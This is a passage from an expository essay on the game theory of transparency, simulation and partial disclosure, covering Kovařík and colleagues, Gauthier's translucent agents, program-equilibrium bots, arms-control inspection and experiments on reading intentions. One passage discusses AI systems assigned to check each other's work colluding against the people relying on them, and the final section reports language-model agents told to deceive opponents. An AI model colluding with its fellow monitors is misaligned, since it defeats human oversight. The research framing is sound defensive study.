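At 85%, Alice only just gets her $2,000 back. Bob can go lower still, because by the time she decides whether to trust the robot, she has already spent that money. She will then trust any robot that is at least as good as walking out, meaning one that cooperates at least 100/120 of the time, or about 83.3%. (At exactly that rate she is indifferent, and Kovařík and colleagues assume that she does what suits Bob. Otherwise he could raise the rate to 83.4%, which would leave her with an expected $80.)

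If Bob's robot cooperated more than 83.3% of the time, he would be giving money away. If it cooperated less often, Alice would walk out after simulating it, so it might as well always defect. Bob therefore sends either a robot that cooperates exactly 83.3% of the time or one that always defects. In both cases, Alice would pay $2,000 to simulate it and gain nothing, so she doesn't simulate. They are then back in the ordinary game, where she walks out and neither earns anything.

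Lowering the fee doesn't help with mixed-strategy simulation, where Alice loses the fee even if it is one cent. With pure-strategy simulation, both players' average payoffs approach 20 as the fee falls towards zero.

Bob's private randomness costs him $20,000 on average. If his robot couldn't randomise and Alice knew this, she could work out its exact action from its probabilities, and the deal would go ahead as before. He can't solve the problem by promising to send a robot that always cooperates, since he would still be tempted to send a slightly worse one.

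Shading works well for a leader whose policy the follower can see for free. Conitzer illustrates this with a game in which the row player leads:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Up** | 1, 1 | 3, 0 |
| **Down** | 0, 0 | 2, 1 |

A leader who commits to Down gets 2, because the follower answers with Right. A leader who commits to playing Down 51% of the time and Up 49% gets 2.49, because Right is still the follower's better answer. By moving closer to an even split, the leader can get as close to 2.5 as they like. This works only if the follower can't see which move is drawn. Otherwise, the follower would answer Up with Left, and the leader would average 1.51 with the 51/49 split. In the trust game, Bob tries to take the same advantage of Alice, but she has to pay to see his policy, and that policy leaves her no gain to cover the payment.

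### Robots that see Alice's move first

Kovařík and colleagues prove that mixed-strategy simulation fails in the same way whenever Alice moves first and the robot sees her move before it responds, assuming the robot never picks a response if another would be better for both players. In these games, mixed-strategy simulation never creates an equilibrium that is better for both players than every equilibrium without it. The trust game counts as one of these games because the robot's choice matters only if Alice has trusted it.

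The proof relies on Bob being able to program a separate response to each of Alice's moves. Let *v* be the most that Alice can guarantee herself whatever the robot does, which is 0 in the trust game. If Alice makes any move other than the one she would choose after simulating, the robot can do whatever is best for Bob. This is also worst for Alice, because the robot never chooses a response when another would be better for both players, and it leaves her with at most *v*. The robot then needs to give her only *v* after the move she would choose. Bob does at least as well as before, but Alice now gets *v* minus the fee if she simulates, and she could have had *v* without paying the fee.

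### Trusting the robot part of the way

Alice is in a stronger position if she has a good alternative to full trust and the robot can't tell which she has chosen. Suppose she can secretly register the business in a country with higher taxes but safer banks, which reduces both the profit and the amount the robot can steal.

| | Robot cooperates | Robot defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Alice trusts it fully** | 20, 20 | −100, 100 |
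| **Alice trusts it partly** | 10, 10 | −25, 25 |
| **Alice walks out** | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

If the robot cooperates with probability *p*, Alice averages 35*p* − 25 from partial trust and 120*p* − 100 from full trust. Full trust is better for her only if *p* is above 75/85, or about 88.2%. At that rate, Bob averages 29.4 if Alice trusts the robot fully. If he lowers the rate any further, she switches to partial trust and his average drops to about 11.8, so he has to stop there. Alice averages 5.9 with the 88.2% robot, which is more than the 2 she loses by simulating it.

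There is now an equilibrium in which both profit. Bob usually sends the 88.2% robot, but 8% of the time he sends one that always defects. Alice simulates 31% of the time, then trusts the first robot fully and walks out on the second. Otherwise she gives partial trust without simulating. Simulating lowers her payoff by 2 but avoids the loss of 25 from partly trusting a defector, so she is indifferent between simulating and giving partial trust when 2/25, or 8%, of the robots are defectors. She averages about 3.4 and Bob about 17.2.

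Bob's private randomness no longer prevents the deal, but it still costs both players money. If Alice could see the robot's exact action, they would average 17.6 and 20, as in the simpler game.

Partial trust has to offer Alice more than a scaled-down version of full trust. She could halve her exposure by tossing a coin and trusting the robot fully only on heads. On average, she would then gain 10 if the robot cooperated and lose 50 if it defected. Partial trust offers the same gain of 10 but risks only 25. Kovařík and colleagues show that mixed-strategy simulation helps in a class of such games, as long as some lesser degree of trust has a better ratio of gain to risk than full trust, and Bob values full trust enough not to settle for less.

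The robot must be unable to tell partial trust from full trust. Otherwise, it could always defect against partial trust and cooperate 83.3% of the time with full trust. Neither kind of trust would then be better for Alice than walking out, as the theorem predicts.

### When the players also have to coordinate

Mixed-strategy simulation can also help when the players have to find each other before they can trust each other. In one of Kovařík and colleagues' examples, Alice and Bob each choose one of two ventures without consulting the other. If they choose different ones, both get 0. Either can opt out instead and get 1. If they choose the same venture, Alice can trust Bob or walk out:

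| | Robot cooperates | Robot defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Alice trusts** | 20, 20 | −99, 40 |
| **Alice walks out of the first venture** | 10, −99 | 10, −99 |
| **Alice walks out of the second venture** | 9, −99 | 9, −99 |

Without simulation, Bob would defect in either venture if Alice trusted him, so she would walk out. Bob would then lose 99, so both opt out.

With simulation, Bob lowers his robot's probability of cooperating until Alice is indifferent between trusting it and walking out. The robot cooperates 109/119 of the time (91.6%) in the first venture and 108/119 (90.8%) in the second. Alice expects 10 from the first and 9 from the second, while Bob expects 21.68 and 21.85, so they prefer different ventures.

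If simulating reduces Alice's payoff by 1, there is an equilibrium in which Bob chooses Alice's favourite venture eight times out of nine and his own otherwise. Alice simulates 129 times out of 130, and otherwise trusts him in her favourite venture without simulating. Her average payoff is 8.9 and his is 21.7, compared with 1 each if they opt out. Bob's strategy leaves Alice nothing to gain from checking whether to trust his robot, but by simulating she also learns which venture it will choose, and that is still worth the lost payoff.

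This equilibrium is fragile. If Bob chose his own favourite slightly too often, Alice would simulate every time. He would then choose it every time, she would have no reason to simulate, and both would opt out. If coordination is the only problem, as when two people try to meet at one of several cafés, simulation can prevent missed meetings but can't improve on agreeing on the best café.

### Revealing the method but not the password

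The startup partner from earlier refused to join because a founder who could see the partner's password would steal the money. With mixed-strategy simulation, the founder learns only that the partner's program picks each of the 456,976 passwords with equal probability. That is too little information to make attempting the theft worth the risk of jail, so the partner joins and both get 100. But the partner needs to randomise well. If the program picked one password 95% of the time, the founder would learn that and use it.

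In this case, revealing the probabilities neither helps nor hurts, because the partnership would also go ahead without any simulation. Kovařík and colleagues add a password to the partial-trust game to show that revealing only the probabilities can be better than revealing either nothing or everything. Each player can also refuse to take part, which costs both of them 200. If they play, Bob must put everything he has above that level in an account protected by one of three passwords. Alice can take slightly more than the account holds by guessing the password correctly, but a wrong guess costs her twice what a correct one would earn.

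If Alice can't simulate Bob's robot, she walks out as before, and both get 0. If she can cheaply see its exact actions, she learns the password, so Bob would do slightly worse by playing than by refusing. When simulation costs 0.1, he refuses at least 90% of the time and both lose heavily. If she can see only the probabilities of its actions, Bob picks the password at random. A guess is right one time in three and loses her money on average, so she leaves the account alone. They can then match their payoffs in the partial-trust game without the password, averaging about 5.8 and 17.2.

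Kovařík and colleagues' privacy theorem is that in some games, mixed-strategy simulation, but not pure-strategy simulation, makes possible an outcome that is better for both players than any without simulation. The reverse is true in the plain trust game, so they conclude that neither kind of simulation is better in general. The table gives the average payoffs in four of the games as the cost of simulating approaches zero, with the simulator's payoff first. Where there are several equilibria, it shows the one that is best for both players.

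| Game | Nothing revealed | Probabilities revealed | Exact action revealed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust game | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 20, 20 |
| Trust game with partial trust | 0, 0 | 5.9, 17.2 | 20, 20 |
| Guessing one of ten numbers | −0.8, 0.8 | −0.8, 0.8 | 1, −1 |
| Startup with a password | 100, 100 | 100, 100 | 0, 0 |

In the two trust games, Alice is afraid of what the robot will do, and choosing at random leaves it room to cheat her a little. In the other two games, the simulated player is afraid of what the simulator will do with the answer, and knowing the player's probabilities gives the simulator nothing useful. An agent with both problems could decide deterministically whether to cooperate, and save its private randomness for the password.

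### Learning the probabilities

All this assumes that Alice learns the probabilities exactly. She may find them in the robot's code if she can read it, but if she can only run the robot, she sees one draw per run and has to estimate the probabilities from many runs. After 100 runs of an 88.2% robot, her estimate would typically be off by about three percentage points, so she could easily mistake an 85% robot for one that deserves full trust.

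Watching an agent for long enough can also reveal how likely it is to take each action. Models of security patrols often assume that an attacker learns how frequently the guards visit each place, but not where they will be tomorrow. *Computing Equilibria with Partial Commitment* (2016) studies games in which followers can tell only some of the leader's actions apart. For example, an attacker might see a patrol but not know what it is searching for. In simulated games, a little observability gave the leader most of the benefit of full observability, although in the worst case hiding even a little more could leave the leader much worse off.

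## How much of itself should an agent reveal?

Most people can hide some of their intentions but not all. The philosopher David Gauthier called such people *translucent*, and in *Morals by Agreement* (1986) he worked out how well they have to read each other before they are better off being people who keep agreements. In earlier work he had assumed that people see each other's dispositions perfectly, but he weakened this assumption after Parfit drew attention to it.

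### How translucent is enough?

Gauthier imagines people who meet at random and play a Prisoner's Dilemma once. A *straightforward maximiser* always defects. A *constrained maximiser* cooperates with anyone who seems to be another constrained maximiser, and defects against everyone else. The calculation needs five quantities:

- Someone who betrays a cooperator gets 1, and the victim gets 0.
- *u″* is what each player gets if both cooperate, and *u′* is what each gets if both defect, with 0 < *u′* < *u″* < 1.
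- *r* is the proportion of the population who are constrained maximisers.
- *p* is the probability that two constrained maximisers recognise each other and cooperate.
- *q* is the probability that a constrained maximiser mistakes a straightforward maximiser for a partner, and so gets betrayed.

If nobody ever recognised anybody, everyone would get *u′*. A constrained maximiser gains *u″* − *u′* on top of this by meeting and recognising another, but loses *u′* when a straightforward maximiser fools them. On average, they get

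*u′* + *rp*(*u″* − *u′*) − (1 − *r*)*qu′*.

A straightforward maximiser gains 1 − *u′* by fooling a constrained one, and so averages

*u′* + *rq*(1 − *u′*).

The first average is higher than the second when

*p*/*q* > (1 − *u′*)/(*u″* − *u′*) + (1 − *r*)*u′*/(*r*(*u″* − *u′*)).

The first term on the right compares the gain from betraying a cooperator with the gain from cooperating. The second accounts for what constrained maximisers lose to people who fool them, so it grows as constrained maximisers become rarer.

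If *u′* = 1/3, *u″* = 2/3 and *r* = 1/2, the two terms are 2 and 1, so *p*/*q* must be more than 3. Constrained maximisers who recognise each other 90% of the time meet this condition if they are fooled less than 30% of the time. With the payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 used earlier, the ratio must be more than 2.5.

With Gauthier's payoffs, the ratio they need depends on how common they are:

| Constrained maximisers in the population | *p*/*q* must be more than |
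|---|---|
| 90% | 2.1 |
| 50% | 3 |
| 25% | 5 |
| 10% | 11 |

People who can't tell the two kinds apart and cooperate with everyone have *p* = *q* = 1, which is never enough because the first term alone is always above 1. If constrained maximisers are never fooled and sometimes recognise each other, they do better however rare they are.

Franssen (1994), in *Constrained maximization reconsidered*, refined the calculation to allow for accidental exploitation, which can happen when one constrained maximiser recognises another but isn't recognised in return. Franssen also argued that Gauthier's reasoning works only for a single person joining a population that follows fixed rules. If everyone is choosing a disposition, *r* depends on what they choose. Suppose *p*/*q* is exactly 3. A person then does better as a constrained maximiser if more than half the population are constrained maximisers,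 and worse if fewer than half are. The same degree of translucency can therefore support a society where everyone cooperates or one where nobody does.

### Swindlers who look honest

The game theorist Ken Binmore thinks Gauthier assumed too much. Binmore (2006), in *Why do people cooperate?*, calls it the "Transparent Disposition Fallacy" to believe that people can reliably show each other how they are disposed to act. Charles Darwin considered and rejected a similar idea about facial expressions, and Binmore adds that any newspaper contains plenty of stories about successful deceit. Binmore (1988), in *Social Contract II*, similarly argues that announcing a commitment in bargaining is not the same as making one. A theorist who assumes that people can bind themselves has to explain what makes them keep their commitments.

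Gauthier's defence was that people are too translucent to deceive each other reliably. They can also get better at reading others, and constrained maximisers have a strong reason to do so, because their disposition benefits them only if they can find partners and avoid cheats.

The newspaper stories are weaker evidence than they seem, since Gauthier's condition allows for a lot of successful deceit, and reporters seldom hear about swindles that the victims saw through. But swindlers can practise too. If they learned to fool constrained maximisers 45% of the time instead of 30%, while *p* stayed at 90%, the ratio would fall to 2. With Gauthier's payoffs, constrained maximisers would then do worse however many of them there were. So the argument depends on whether detection keeps up with deception, which the formula doesn't show.

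Binmore explains cooperation differently. Slightly more than half of experimental subjects cooperate in their first Prisoner's Dilemma, which he attributes to habits they formed in repeated dealings, where others can punish a cheat later. In experiments on paying for shared goods, about 90% of subjects contribute nothing after practice. However, subjects in such experiments usually don't know who they are playing, so these results don't test whether people can read each other face to face.

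Parfit accepted for the sake of argument that people are too translucent to fake a disposition, but he still rejected Gauthier's view that acting on a disposition must be rational if it was rational to acquire. In *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality* (2001), Parfit imagines two people on a desert island who can see through each other. One regularly threatens to set off a bomb, hoping to enslave the other, who can stay free only by becoming someone who ignores threats. That may be the best disposition to have, but if a threat came anyway, ignoring it could be fatal. An engineer designing a program can leave this dispute aside, because they only have to decide which disposition to build.

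### A leaked plan or a single number

The agents in Gauthier's theory reveal their general character. In *Game Theory with Translucent Players* (2013), Joseph Halpern and Rafael Pass consider players whose plans may leak. Each player thinks that if they changed their plan, the other might notice and respond.

Suppose two players intend to cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma, and Row thinks about defecting. If Column would notice with probability *ε* and defect as well, Row's expected payoff from defecting is 5(1 − *ε*) + *ε* = 5 − 4*ε*. Cooperating yields 3, so defecting is no better if *ε* is at least 1/2. Row can therefore reasonably cooperate without knowing anything about Column's character, as long as Row expects to be caught at least half the time.

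Halpern and Pass rule out an action only if its best possible outcome is worse than the worst possible outcome of some other action. Cooperating can earn 3, while defecting can earn as little as 1, so cooperation survives this test. Defection survives too. Players have no reason to switch to cooperation if they expect each other to defect and expect no reward for switching.

*Similarity-based Cooperative Equilibrium* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) lets agents see even less. As Duclaux and colleagues describe the setting, each program sees a single number measuring how similar it is to the other, and uses it to set its probability of cooperating. CliqueBot did something like this, but it could only tell whether the two programs were identical. Oesterheld and colleagues proved that a suitable measure of difference can support the same cooperative outcomes as full access to each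 other's code. They also found that simple machine-learning agents could learn to cooperate this way if they were first trained to cooperate with copies of themselves and defect against random opponents.

A noisy measure can still deter defection. Suppose two matching programs both cooperate if the reported difference is small and defect if it is large. The report wrongly shows a large difference between matching programs with probability *a*, and correctly shows one with probability *b* when one player substitutes a program that always defects. Each matching program averages 3(1 − *a*) + *a* = 3 − 2*a*, while the substitute averages 5(1 − *b*) + *b* = 5 − 4*b*. The substitution brings no gain if *b* is at least (1 + *a*)/2. With a false alarm rate of 10%, for example, the measure has to detect the substitution at least 55% of the time.

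A similarity score also reveals little that a thief could use. A thief who knows that a stranger's program is 80% similar to their own still can't work out its password, unless the shared part is the part that chooses passwords. But the measure has to reflect the differences that matter for cooperation. If a program could start cheating without changing its score, the cheating would be undetectable and cooperation would collapse.

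### Eight programs that partly see each other

Duclaux and colleagues varied how much programs know about each other and looked for the point at which cooperation begins. They used the same eight programs as in the population simulations described earlier. When each can read the other fully, they behave as follows:

| Program | What it does within this library |
|---|---|
| CooperateBot | Always cooperates |
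| DefectBot | Always defects |
| TitForTatBot | Does what the other program would do to CooperateBot |
| DBot | Does the opposite of what the other program would do to DefectBot |
| OBot | Cooperates only with CooperateBot |
| EBot | Defects against CooperateBot, DefectBot and DBot, and cooperates with the rest |
| DupocBot | Cooperates only if it can prove that the other program will |
| CupodBot | Defects only if it can prove that the other program will |

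Under partial transparency, a program receives the probability that it is facing each of the eight programs. It adds up the probabilities for the programs it would cooperate with, and cooperates if the total reaches a set level, called its *caution*. A program with a caution of 0.8, for instance, cooperates only if there is at least an 80% chance that it is facing a program it would cooperate with.

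The researchers generated these probabilities in two ways. One compared programs by behaviour, counting the opponents that two programs would treat differently. The other compared them by code, counting the edits needed to turn one program's structure into the other's. For both, they defined transparency as the fraction of the uncertainty about the other program's identity that the signal removes, and raised it from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01. At each step, they recalculated the equilibria and reran the population simulations.

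At caution levels of 0.5 and above, cooperation appeared suddenly as transparency increased. With behavioural signals and a caution of 0.8, every equilibrium at a transparency of 0.47 was mutual defection. At 0.48 there was an equilibrium with full cooperation, and every simulated population reached it. With a caution of 0.5, the change came at a transparency of 0.14 for behavioural signals and 0.07 for signals based on code. Programs with a caution of 1 cooperated only under full transparency, since they had to be certain.

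DupocBot shows most clearly why such small amounts of information can be enough. It would cooperate with three of the eight programs (CooperateBot, TitForTatBot and other DupocBots), so if it considers all eight equally likely, the total probability of those three is 37.5%. With a caution of 0.5, it therefore defects when it has no information about the other program. The signal only has to raise the total above 50% when the other program is one of the three, and keep it below 50% when the other program is a defector. With a caution of 0.2, DupocBot would cooperate even without any information, and any defector could exploit it.

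Below the threshold, populations ended up defecting, except in three narrow ranges of low transparency where behavioural signals kept them cycling without settling. These results assume certain proofs are too long for the programs to find. If the proofs are short enough to find, full cooperation still appears at high transparency, but not at a single clean threshold.

Mutual defection remained an equilibrium at every level of transparency, because DefectBot defects no matter what the other player reveals. Like Gauthier's translucent people, programs that are transparent enough to each other to cooperate may still fail to do so.

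The researchers were interested in preventing cooperation, because AI systems assigned to check each other's work might instead collude against the people relying on them. Whoever assigns these checks may want the AI systems to know less about each other than they would choose to reveal. In these experiments, keeping disclosure just below the threshold prevented full cooperation as well as complete secrecy did, but relying on that margin would be risky when nobody knows exactly where the threshold is.

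### When looking should cost something

More transparency helped in these experiments because the programs had nothing that others could steal. When they do, an intermediate amount may be best. Kovařík and colleagues point out that the best outcome for both players sometimes requires simulation to be neither free nor prohibitively expensive. In their example, Alice would pay up to 100 to simulate Bob if that let her steal his share of a joint project, and up to 300 if it protected her from his plan to cheat her in a guessing game.

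Whether the project can go ahead depends on the cost of simulation, *c*. If Bob chooses the guessing game with probability *g*, simulating is worth 100(1 − *g*) + 300*g* to Alice. She is willing to randomise only if this equals *c*, so *g* = (*c* − 100)/200. Her average payoff is then about 100 − 250*g*.

| Cost of simulating | Bob tries to cheat | Alice averages | Bob averages |
|---|---|---|---|
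| Below 100 | No deal | 0 | 0 |
| 101 | 0.5% | 98.75 | 75 |
| 140 | 20% | 50 | 75 |
| 180 | 40% | 0 | 75 |
| Above 180 | No deal | 0 | 0 |

This works only because protection is worth more to Alice than theft. If theft were worth more, any price low enough to allow checking would also allow theft. An agent in that position has to control what others see or what they can do with it.

### Showing a secret only to those who won't use it

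An agent can reveal how it makes decisions and still keep a password secret by choosing the password at random in private. But many secrets are facts that an agent can't choose at random, such as how strong its army is or whether its invention works.

Suppose an inventor wants to sell an invention to a manufacturer, and only one in four inventions works. A working one is worth 100 to the manufacturer and 40 to the inventor, and the rest are worthless. A manufacturer who can't tell whether an invention works will pay at most 25, and inventors with working designs won't sell for that. The inventor could prove that the invention works by showing the design, but then the manufacturer could copy it without paying. The economist Kenneth Arrow described this difficulty in 1962.

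Anthony DiGiovanni and Jesse Clifton studied a solution in *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (2023), where agents can make both what they reveal and what they do depend on what the other side has committed to. In the inventor's case, the inventor's program could check the manufacturer's program before revealing anything. It would show the design only if the manufacturer's program was bound to pay 70 for a working invention and to make no other use of what it learned. Each side would then gain 30 from a working invention.

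DiGiovanni and Clifton proved a folk theorem for such agents. It gives conditions under which the agents can reach outcomes that nobody could improve on without making someone worse off, even after all the private facts are known. If each program's disclosure depends on the other's, checking could go on forever. DiGiovanni and Clifton avoid this in much the same way as Oesterheld's grounded program does.

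A commitment not to use a secret has to last as long as the secret is valuable. A program that runs once and is then deleted can easily keep this commitment. But a manufacturer's engineers can't forget a design they have seen, and it may be impossible to tell whether the design influenced their next product.

Optional disclosure can still pressure people who would rather not disclose. Once inventors can safely show a working design, everyone who has one has a reason to show it, so the manufacturer will assume that anyone who refuses has nothing to show. Economists call this *unravelling*. An inventor who refuses for another reason, such as drawings that would also reveal a second invention, will look like a fraud.

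### Opening one routine

An agent can also limit what it reveals by making only one part of itself readable. Participants in a 2012 online discussion considered this for agents that can rewrite their own code. One argued that an agent that wants to cooperate, or to make a credible threat, should write its code so that others can easily prove things about it. Another replied that simplifying all of its code might make the agent less intelligent. The agent would also have to know how others would read its code, and a change that suited one reader might put off another.

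A third participant suggested that the agent could write a simple routine for a single interaction and let that routine decide. The rest of the agent could stay complicated, and would take over again when the interaction ended or the routine no longer applied. Parfit's hitchhiker wouldn't need to reveal his whole character to the driver if he could hand control of $1,000 to a routine that pays on arrival. If something went wrong, he would lose only that $1,000.

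The sceptic accepted the idea but worried that the routine might contain an exploitable mistake. A readable routine gives attackers time to look for one. They might appear to cooperate while a hidden part of their own code searches for it. For example, if the hitchhiker's routine pays whenever his phone reports that he is in the city, a driver could fake the phone's location and leave him in the desert.

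Letting the rest of the agent take over when the routine no longer applies also creates a problem for the partner. If the hitchhiker can cancel the routine whenever something unexpected happens, he can cancel it on arrival and claim that something did. So the driver must be able to read the conditions for cancelling, and the hidden part of the agent must have no other way to stop the payment. The driver needs proof of this, but doesn't need to understand the hidden part.

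### Inspectors and targets

Countries face the same problem when they negotiate limits on weapons. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that the main obstacle is monitoring. Inspectors have to see enough to be sure a country is keeping the agreement, but what they see may also help its rivals attack it. They find evidence of this trade-off in the great-power rivalry of the 1920s and 1930s, the Cold War, and Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War. Together, these arms races account for almost 40% of the world's arming over the past two centuries.

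United Nations inspectors searched for banned weapons in Iraq, whose government also feared being overthrown. Some of the places where it might hide weapons also protected its leaders. Press reports in early 1999 revealed that American intelligence had used the inspections to eavesdrop on Saddam Hussein's security forces. A few weeks earlier, American and British forces had bombed Iraq, targeting some of the same security organisations. Iraq's leaders therefore had a reason to obstruct inspectors even at sites with no weapons, and outsiders could easily mistake the obstruction for evidence of hidden weapons.

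A deal that both sides want can be impossible to make. Suppose a country has ten military sites and might hide a banned weapon at one of them. Its rival will sign a treaty only if inspectors would have at least a 60% chance of finding the weapon, so they would have to search six sites. The country believes it could not survive a surprise attack by a rival that knew the layout of more than four sites. No number of searches is acceptable to both, even if the country does not intend to cheat.

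If the rival trusted the host country's intentions more, it might settle for four searches. An instrument that detects the weapon and gives only a yes or no reading would also help, because inspectors could take it to all ten sites without seeing the layout of any. But both sides would want to take the instrument apart first, the rival to check that the host hadn't rigged it to read no, and the host to check that it wasn't secretly recording anything else.

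## What happens when people and language models can read each other?

Gauthier's argument depends on how well people can read each other, which experimenters can measure. The economist Robert Frank and the psychologists Thomas Gilovich and Dennis Regan did so in *The Evolution of One-Shot Cooperation* (1993). Groups of three strangers talked for half an hour, knowing they would then play a single Prisoner's Dilemma with each of the others. They could promise to cooperate. Each subject then privately chose whether to cooperate with each partner and predicted what that partner would do. Mutual cooperation paid $2 each and mutual defection $1 each. A lone defector got $3 and their partner got nothing.

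| | Cooperated | Defected |
|---|---|---|
| **Partners expected to cooperate** | 80.7% | 19.3% |
| **Partners expected to defect** | 43.2% | 56.8% |
| **All partners** | 73.7% | 26.3% |

A prediction of defection was a useful warning, since partners who were predicted to defect did so more than twice as often as average. But overall the predictions were right only about 76% of the time, and always predicting cooperation would have been right 74% of the time.

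The figures also imply that subjects expected cooperation from about 89% of the cooperators and about 60% of the defectors, so they read each other better than chance. If two cooperators recognise each other 0.89 × 0.89 = 79% of the time, Gauthier's ratio *p*/*q* is about 1.3. For constrained maximisers to do better than cheats, it would have to be above 2.4 with these payoffs and this many cooperators.

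In *We Can See Inside*, Sparks, Burleigh and Barclay (2016) combined the results of three similar experiments with those of earlier replications. They confirmed that people can predict each other's choices better than chance after a short conversation, even when everyone knows about the game beforehand and so has a reason to deceive. *Mindreading and Manipulation in an Ecology of Prisoner’s Dilemma Games* describes a possible evolutionary arms race between reading other people and manipulating them, which could end in a standoff or with one ability ahead.

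The results may also depend on who takes part. In *Does Studying Economics Inhibit Cooperation?*, Frank, Gilovich and Regan (1993) asked whether learning the economist's model of self-interest makes people more selfish. Economics students defected about 60% of the time and other students about 39%, but the gap nearly disappeared when they could make promises.

These experiments tested whether being readable helps people find partners, but not whether it exposes them to theft. With the payoffs above, defecting earns $1 more whatever the partner does, so a cheat gains nothing by predicting the partner correctly.

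### Cooperating without looking at the cost

People also notice how others make decisions. Someone who agrees to help a friend move house before asking how many stairs there are may seem a better friend than someone who asks first. Jordan, Hoffman and colleagues tested this idea in two experiments in *Uncalculating cooperation is used to signal trustworthiness* (2016). In the first, subjects decided whether to pay to help another person, and could choose whether to see the exact cost first. An observer then decided how much money to entrust to the subject, who could keep it all. The second experiment measured how long subjects spent considering the cost.

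Subjects checked the cost of helping less often, and decided faster, when they knew observers would see how they decided. Those who helped without calculating were also more trustworthy with the observers' money.

Hoffman, Yoeli and Nowak had offered an explanation in *Cooperate without looking* (2015). In their model, one player can look at how tempting it is to defect before deciding whether to cooperate. The other player sees whether the first one looked and decides whether to continue the relationship.

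Suppose Ann earns 10 from each round in which she cooperates with Ben, and each round has an 80% chance of being followed by another. A lasting relationship is then worth 10/(1 − 0.8) = 50 to her. Defecting would usually earn her 20, but one time in ten it would earn her 100. Ben gets 10 when she cooperates and loses 200 when she defects.

If Ann always looks, she will defect whenever she sees the 100, because it is more than the 50 the relationship is worth to her. Ben then expects 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 200 = −11 per round, so he leaves. If she doesn't look, defecting is worth only 0.9 × 20 + 0.1 × 100 = 28 to her on average, which is less than 50, so she cooperates and Ben stays. If Ben leaves anyone who looks, Ann does better by not looking. Not looking also makes her easier to predict, because Ben doesn't need to know how tempted she is.

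In this model, chance determines how demanding each favour is, and so how tempting it is to refuse. If Ben could choose this himself, he might ask for much more from someone who agrees before hearing what the favour is. Refusing to weigh a favour before agreeing can therefore both earn trust and invite exploitation.

The experimental evidence is weaker than the theory. Holzmeister, Johannesson and colleagues (2024), in *Examining the replicability of online experiments selected by a decision market*, repeated 26 online experiments, testing one central result from each. Jordan and colleagues' result was among the 12 that failed to replicate, although the new sample had 1,826 observations, compared with 735 in the original. This counts against that result, but not necessarily against their other findings.

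*Acting without considering personal costs signals trustworthiness in helpers but not punishers* (Engeler and Raihani, 2024) found that helping without checking the cost signals trustworthiness. The evidence that observers trust such helpers more was mixed, so an uncalculating helper may deserve more trust without getting it. The pattern didn't extend to people who paid to punish a wrongdoer. Engeler and Raihani had suggested that punishment might differ because someone who hesitates to punish may be worried about harming the other person rather than about the cost.

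### Tournaments between people's programs

In 2013, a contributor to the forum LessWrong ran a Prisoner's Dilemma tournament in which each program received its opponent's source code. Each of the 21 entries played every other entry once and had ten seconds to choose. According to *Prisoner's dilemma tournament results*, the top three entries ignored the code and chose at random.

One reader then reran the tournament 100 times to reduce the effect of luck:

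| Entry | How it played | First run | Average of reruns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Margaret Sy | Defected at random, about 80% of the time | 39 | 35.0 |
| rpglover64 | Chose at random with even odds | 38 | 32.0 |
| THE BLACK KNIGHT | Chose at random with even odds | 36 | 32.5 |
| selbram | Defected against everyone | 34 | 36.2 |
| Quinn | Defected against all but unconditional cooperators | 33 | 37.1 |
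| CooperateBot | Always cooperated | 24 | 26.1 |

The random programs had done well by luck. The programs that did best on average almost always defected, and they could do so because many opponents didn't detect it. Nearly all the programs that cooperated with selbram's entry would also have cooperated with a program that simply defects.

Some entrants tried to analyse their opponents and failed. One program crashed whenever it simulated an opponent that itself ran other code. Another entrant removed most of the analysis from their program at the last minute because of bugs. Several entrants had prepared for sophisticated opponents but met mostly simple ones. Every program was transparent, since its opponent had its full text, but few programs could use that text to predict a move.

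The scoring discouraged cooperation too. Only the highest scorer won the prize, so an entrant could gain by making rivals lose points. Quinn's program waited nine seconds before defecting so that an opponent simulating it might run out of time and score 0 instead of 1.

A successor tournament in 2014 gave the programs a safe, built-in way to simulate each other, and each match lasted 100 rounds. Eleven programs entered, and the weaker ones were eliminated as the tournament went on. In 963 of 1,000 runs, the same three programs reached the final and cooperated with each other throughout. All three worked in roughly the same way. They simulated the opponent to find out whether it would punish a defection, then cooperated if it would and defected if it wouldn't. They therefore used the same test to decide which opponents to cooperate with and to find the ones they could safely cheat.

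However, the cooperation may have come more from repetition than from simulation. One program played a version of tit for tat without simulating its opponents and had the second-highest average score in the opening stage. Simulation mattered most near the end of a match, when a program that looks only at past moves can't punish a final betrayal.

### Programs written by language models

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can do some of the reading that was too hard for the entrants in 2013. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) gave models the code of 239 programs for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and asked them to predict whether each would cooperate for ten rounds with a program that always cooperates. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88% of the time after the researchers removed comments and replaced revealing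 names, and 84% of the time when they scrambled every name in the code. The models did worse on programs that randomise.

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then had the model Kimi-K2 write programs to play against each other. Each contest had ten stages, and in each stage the two programs played ten rounds. Before writing a new program, the model saw the opponent's previous program and the results so far. The programs could also read each other's current code while playing. Some copies of the model were told only to maximise their score, others to do so as cooperatively as possible, and others to deceive the opponent where that would help.

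They played the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and the *Coin Game*, in which two players move around a grid collecting red and blue coins. A player earns 1 point for taking any coin, but the opponent loses 2 if the coin is the opponent's colour.

All three kinds of agent generally did best against the cooperative kind. The other two exploited it only moderately, because it wrote defences against the tricks it found in their code. Deceptive agents tried to exploit their opponents most often but didn't score much better than them. After the first stage, 90.1% of programs showed some sign of responding to the opponent's previous program.

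The programs themselves read code most in the first stage, though, and much less afterwards. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the model settled on simple variants of tit for tat, which react to the opponent's past moves. As in the 2014 tournament, it's hard to tell how much of the cooperation came from transparency, because repeated play can support cooperation without it.

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also calculated what would happen if higher-scoring kinds of agent became more common. In the Coin Game, the agents that cared only about their score took over. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a population could end up entirely cooperative or entirely deceptive, depending on the starting mix.

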